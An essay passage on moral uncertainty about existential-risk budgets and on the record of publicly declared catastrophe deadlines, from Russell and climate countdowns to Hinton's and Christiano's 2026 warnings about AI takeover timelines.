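Few people are certain which of these methods is right. Suppose someone has 40 per cent confidence in a longtermist view that would give existential risk the whole budget, and 60 per cent in a view concerned with present people that would give it a tenth. If they divide the budget between the two views in proportion to their confidence in each, existential risk gets 46 per cent.

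Another option is to compare how much is at stake on each view. But if the longtermist view implies that the future matters a million times more than the present, it outweighs the others even when we have only 1 per cent confidence in it, and the problem of fanaticism returns. MacAskill and Assadi describe a similar problem with claims about how good the best futures could be. For any such claim, there is another that makes the stakes a hundred times greater, and it seems unreasonable to be a hundred times less confident in it, so the most extreme claim always dominates. Philosophers have not agreed on how to compare the stakes between moral views.

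A near date makes this disagreement less important. People who care only about those now alive have little reason to prevent a catastrophe in 2150, but one in 2035 threatens them and their children. If the nearer date raised the risk's share under the second view from 10 to 40 per cent, the combined share would rise from 46 to 64 per cent, even though the share under the longtermist view would stay at 100 per cent.

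## What happens when deadlines are declared in public

A near date can justify a larger budget only if voters and officials believe it, so people who expect a catastrophe have a reason to publicize the date. They have done so for at least 75 years, and enough of the dates have passed to compare their predictions with what happened.

When a deadline passes without visible harm, people tend to conclude that the warning was wrong. That may be true, but people may also have acted on the warning and prevented the harm, or the date may have marked a limit, such as a quantity of emissions, that the world exceeded without any visible event.

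### Predictions that failed

Bertrand Russell wrongly predicted that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the twentieth century would end in extinction, barbarism or world government. The Japan Times (2016) recounts that he saw world government as the only alternative to the other two, so he was using the date to argue for an enormous political change. UnHerd suggests several reasons the prediction failed, including mutually assured destruction and the weakness of communism.

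Russell's exception for the unforeseeable makes his prediction hard to refute, since almost anything that saved humanity could count as unforeseeable. His mistake was to ignore the possibility that humanity would survive by luck. Its survival is only weak evidence that the danger was small. If the risk of a civilisation-ending nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year, humanity would have had about a 60 per cent chance of getting through fifty years without one, compared with 95 per cent if the risk had been 0.1 per cent a year. Survival is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely at the lower risk.

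Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) recalls a clearer case of a failed prediction. In 1968, the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". No famine on that scale came. Better crops helped to prevent one, but his prediction doesn't count as a warning that people heeded, because he had said no programme would be enough.

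### A warning that people acted on

The millennium bug had a real and exactly known deadline, because many computer programs stored years as two digits and would confuse 2000 with 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little broke. Many people then decided that the danger had been invented.

They may have been partly right, since countries that had prepared much less also had few serious failures. But when a warning leads people to prevent a disaster, it can look afterwards just like a false alarm. Programmers could test the danger by setting a computer's clock forward and watching unrepaired software fail, but no similar test can show whether a treaty was necessary.

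### One hundred months

On 1 August 2008, the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, started a public clock that counted down 100 months. Carbon Brief's *Can we estimate the tipping point into irreversible climate change?* (2012) explains how the campaigners arrived at that number:

1. They took from a 2006 analysis the claim that warming would probably exceed 2°C if greenhouse gases rose above the equivalent of 400 parts per million of carbon dioxide.
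2. They started from the concentration in 2007 and assumed that emissions would grow by 3.3 per cent a year.
3. They added 19 parts per million by 2100 for feedbacks in which warming causes more warming. Eleven climate models had given anything from 19 to 200.
4. They assumed that other influences, such as sunlight and airborne particles, would stay the same.

The campaign's technical note, the New Economics Foundation's *One Hundred Months* (2008), claimed only that after the 100 months it would be "no longer likely" that people could avert potentially irreversible climate change. Climate scientists use "likely" for a chance of at least about two in three. If the chance of staying under 2°C fell from 67 to 65 per cent in December 2016, the claim would be true, although hardly anything would have changed.

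The public version was much more dramatic. In The Guardian's *How are we going to save the world in 99 months?* (2008), the founders wrote that the risk of triggering runaway climate change would go "from amber to red", and the clock's slogan referred to a point of no return. They also reported an immense response, with support from churches and two Nobel Prize winners. At the halfway point, fifty politicians and campaigners signed a letter repeating the deadline. One signatory, Joe Smith of the Open University, told Carbon Brief that he didn't think science could put a date on a critical threshold, and that he thought the urgency was political.

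The clock stopped on 1 December 2016. A few days later, Hulme (2016) wrote in *Deadline-ism* that the climate had certainly not passed a tipping point that week, and that staying below 2°C had not, in any meaningful sense, gone from likely to unlikely on that date. Ten years on, Forster and colleagues' carbon budget for an even chance of staying under 2°C would still last about 25 years at current emissions. The slogan was wrong about what the date meant, though the technical note may have been right about the odds, since an even chance is less than "likely".

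### Three years to safeguard the climate

In June 2017, Christiana Figueres, who had led the UN negotiations that produced the Paris Agreement, published an essay in *Nature* with six other prominent figures and more than 60 co-signatories. They wrote that if emissions kept rising or stayed level after 2020, the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable". They also listed what the world had to achieve by 2020, and Legal Planet checked the list three years later.

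| Target for 2020 | Latest figure when Legal Planet checked |
|---|---|
| Renewables supply at least 30% of electricity | 26.4% in 2019 |
| No new coal plants approved after 2020 | 68 gigawatts of coal power added in 2019, with many more plants planned |
| At least 3% of a city's buildings upgraded to near-zero emissions each year | Under 1.5% of buildings renovated in any way in 2019 |
| Electric vehicles make up at least 15% of new car sales | 2.6% in 2019 |
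| At least $1 trillion a year for climate action | $546 billion in 2018 |

Emissions fell in 2020, but only because the pandemic shut down much of the economy. They are now about as high as they were in 2018.

Unlike Russell, Figueres and her colleagues set a target, and the world missed it. Part of what they warned of has happened, since it is almost certainly too late to start on a path that never exceeds 1.5°C, but the 2°C limit is still within reach. Missing the target does not make their essay a failed prediction like Ehrlich's famine, though Legal Planet counts both among the alarmist deadlines that harm the climate cause. Similarly, a patient who is still smoking and alive in July has not shown that the doctor was wrong to advise quitting by June.

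### The case against climate deadlines

The fullest criticism of public deadlines came after campaigners turned a United Nations report into a slogan about 12 years to save the planet. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes how the broad aim of preventing dangerous climate change became a temperature limit, then a carbon budget, and finally a countdown in years. Years are much easier to grasp than tonnes of carbon dioxide, but a countdown can show only one end date, while the budgets for 1.5°C run out between 2026 and 2034, depending on how much risk people accept.

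Asayama and colleagues also think a tight deadline can encourage governments to move the date instead of cutting emissions. A government can let warming exceed 1.5°C for a while and count the carbon budget only when the temperature comes back down. Or it can turn to solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. They compare this to borrowing time, because it could stop warming quickly without removing any carbon dioxide. The geoengineering would have to continue until people had removed carbon dioxide on a huge scale. In the worst case, talk of an emergency could also help justify authoritarian government.

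A deadline can harm other aims even when nobody abuses it. Asayama and colleagues cite psychological research on scarcity, which found that people short of time or money concentrate on the pressing task and neglect the rest. A government that cares only about meeting a 2030 target may choose a fuel tax that meets it at the expense of poor households. Alarm about a deadline may also persuade mainly people who were already worried and put off everyone else, although lasting climate policy needs support from more than one party.

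They worry most about what happens after the date passes. If the disaster hasn't arrived, people may stop trusting climate science. Hulme, who co-wrote the article, also expects the opposite reaction, since people who believed in the deadline may decide that it is too late to do anything. He also objects on moral grounds. If campaigners base the case for action on what will happen by a certain date, people are left without a reason to act when the date turns out to be wrong, whereas a duty to care for others would still hold.

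Kopp and colleagues (2024) extend the criticism from dates to thresholds in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*. They argue that the term "tipping point" covers systems that behave in very different ways, conveys urgency without giving people a useful basis for action, and leads people to confuse a limit that governments chose, such as 1.5°C, with a physical property of the climate. They would rather scientists described each change specifically. For an ice sheet, that would mean describing how much ice melts, how fast, and whether it could grow back.

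These arguments are mostly about how people would react, and Asayama and colleagues don't measure whether trust fell after any particular date. They also concede that the 2030 deadline may have increased the sense of urgency, as the youth climate movement suggests. In a Grist (2025) interview, Hulme acknowledged that the 1.5°C goal may have had "some mobilizing power initially".

How far the criticism applies to AI depends on whether the risk grows gradually or there is a last date for preventing it. Hulme told Grist that climate change is an incremental risk and that an asteroid is a very bad way to picture it. There is a last date for deflecting an asteroid, and there may be one for AI too if a single badly designed system could take permanent control. The complaint about false precision therefore applies to AI, but the assurance that it is never too late may not.

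### Dates as promises

The best defence of deadlines is that they let people coordinate and be held to account. Carmakers hesitate to build electric cars before there are chargers, and power companies hesitate to install chargers before there are cars. If both expect a ban on petrol cars in 2035, each can invest without waiting for the other. The Montreal Protocol gave rich countries until 1996 to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals called CFCs, and they largely did.

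Dates also let people see when a goal has been missed. Legal Planet could show that the world had missed the targets in the *Nature* essay because Figueres and her colleagues had attached numbers and a year to them. Nobody could have checked whether the world had met a call to expand renewable energy as soon as possible.

This defence covers dates by which somebody has promised to do something. Such dates are easier to justify than dates by which everything will be lost. Hulme's example is the United Nations development goals for 2030, on poverty, sanitation and education. He says that if the world misses them, people will go on reducing poverty for the next five, ten or fifteen years, and nobody claims that 2030 is the last chance.

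### Paying to avoid a threshold

Laboratory experiments give stronger support to the idea that a precise limit helps people cooperate. For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg put 400 students in groups of ten. Each student had ten €0.10 chips and ten €1 chips, and could keep them as money or give them to the group. Each chip given paid every member €0.05. If the group gave fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15.

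There were only 100 cheap chips, so a group had to give at least 50 expensive ones to avoid the loss. Giving an expensive chip costs a player €1 and returns €0.05, so it makes sense only if it lowers the chance of losing €15 by enough. The table shows how this depends on what the players know, assuming that every threshold in the range is equally likely.

| Where the threshold lies | How much one more chip lowers the chance of the loss | Value to the giver | Value to the whole group |
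|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150, with 149 chips given | 100 percentage points | €15.05 | €150.50 |
| Between 145 and 155 | 10 points | €1.55 | €15.50 |
| Between 140 and 160 | 5 points | €0.80 | €8 |
| Between 100 and 200 | 1 point | €0.20 | €2 |

The group always gains more than the €1 that the chip costs. But in the bottom two rows the giver loses money, so each player does better by not giving. With these payoffs, the incentive changes when the range is about 16 chips wide.

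The students behaved much as this predicts. When they knew the threshold, groups usually managed to avoid the loss, even if its size could be anything from €10 to €20. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, cooperation collapsed. In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg tried narrower ranges and found that behaviour differed markedly between ranges above and below a dividing line. A small reduction in uncertainty therefore helps only if it brings the range below that line. The estimated range for the threshold at which the Atlantic circulation would collapse, 1.4 to 8°C, is far above it.

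The result is even an argument for false precision. Suppose scientists know only that the threshold lies between 100 and 200 chips, but announce that it is 150. If everyone believes them and the group gives exactly 150, it has an even chance of avoiding the loss, probably far better than after an honest announcement. But half of such groups would meet the target and still lose their money, and they would be unlikely to believe the next announcement.

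However, the players knew exactly how long they had to decide and were uncertain only about an amount. Someone who knows what is needed but not by when could wait too long if they hold back to see what others give. That risk might make people contribute early or give up, and these experiments can't show which. The players were also students with only a few euros at stake and no voters or industries to answer to. The experiments support stating a known limit precisely, but they are poor evidence for announcing a year in which AI will become uncontrollable.

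### Whether one fear crowds out others

Critics of the AI safety movement often claim that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing, such as discrimination and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others about its present harms or its benefits.

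The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about present harms. In every case, people were much more concerned about present harms to begin with.

This is good evidence against the idea that people must worry less about one danger to worry more about another. But we can't conclude much from it about money or political attention, which are limited. A parliament can't spend the same hours debating both superintelligence and hospitals. We also can't infer the effect of years of warnings from one session with headlines.

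Research on climate messages suggests that alarming language does less to raise concern and urgency than campaigners hope. In *Should we change the term we use for "climate change"?*, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 5,000 Americans using different names for the problem. "Climate crisis" and "climate emergency" produced no more concern or sense of urgency than the familiar "climate change" and "global warming".

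Messages stronger than a change of label do have some effect. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested eleven ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Messages designed to provoke fear and other negative emotions increased people's willingness to share climate information the most, by about 12 per cent. But when people could have trees planted by completing a tedious task, none of the eleven approaches increased their efforts, and several reduced them. So frightening people seems to help spread a warning but is unlikely to get them to do anything difficult. Neither experiment tested how people react when a deadline passes.

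### "Maybe a year"

In September 2026, a researcher resigning from Anthropic warned that AI developers sincerely think their work could wipe out humanity by 2030. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the warnings had jolted some members of Congress, and that senators from both parties hoped to introduce a safety bill within days. The senators were already working on the bill, so it is hard to know how much difference the warnings made.

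A week later, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, gave a shorter deadline. He was one of three speakers at Bernie Sanders's private briefing for senators on 16 September, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) reports that when asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year". His reason was that AI had begun to design better AI.

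Congress had several proposals before it. Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to slow down or shut off dangerous systems. Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and halt advanced AI development until safety rules were in place. But the House was leaving for its election recess, and regulation had stalled in the Senate.

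By November, Hinton was alarmed by the dates given by Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had joined the board of OpenAI's controlling foundation in September. In a lecture in Toronto, Christiano said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and "meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months". Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) quotes Hinton as saying that he used to scare people by talking about ten years, and that hearing Christiano talk about 18 months was terrifying.

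La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports that Christiano put the chance of a takeover at roughly 50 per cent if nobody intervened and the companies built as fast as they could, conditions that a headline can easily omit. In September, he had estimated a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years. The two estimates could be consistent if he expected governments and companies to intervene. But he said in Toronto that the risk stays exceptionally high even with realistic policies, which suggests that he has become more pessimistic.

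Hinton took the warning to European Union leaders in Dublin on 13 November. Ireland's prime minister, Micheál Martin, said afterwards that AI should be designed for the benefit of humanity rather than its "ruination", according to LBC's *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind*. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke of "enormous risks" and compared AI to medicines, which companies must test thoroughly before selling them.

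But the leaders had come largely to discuss how Europe could catch up with the United States and China, and the war in Ukraine took up part of the day. *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the European Council will return to AI on 5 February 2027, twelve weeks later. That is about a sixth of the 18 months that frightened Hinton. In Dublin at least, other concerns seem to have crowded out existential risk more than it crowded out them.

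Jensen Huang, a co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said in September that a 10 per cent risk figure from Hinton was "not grounded on science". He is partly right, because neither Hinton nor Christiano can derive a probability from measurements, but nobody can derive a probability near zero that way either.

Ord fears that people who warned of imminent danger may lose credibility when a named year passes without disaster. Even if Christiano's 15 per cent was exactly right, there is an 85 per cent chance that September 2029 arrives without a catastrophe, and critics will then say he raised a false alarm.

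Hinton's year will be harder to judge, because it is a deadline for acting. If September 2027 passes quietly, he may have been wrong, Congress may have acted in time, or lawmakers may have missed the last good chance without anyone being able to see it yet. He could make the warning easier to check by naming the laws or safeguards he thinks must exist by then and saying how much the risk would rise without them.
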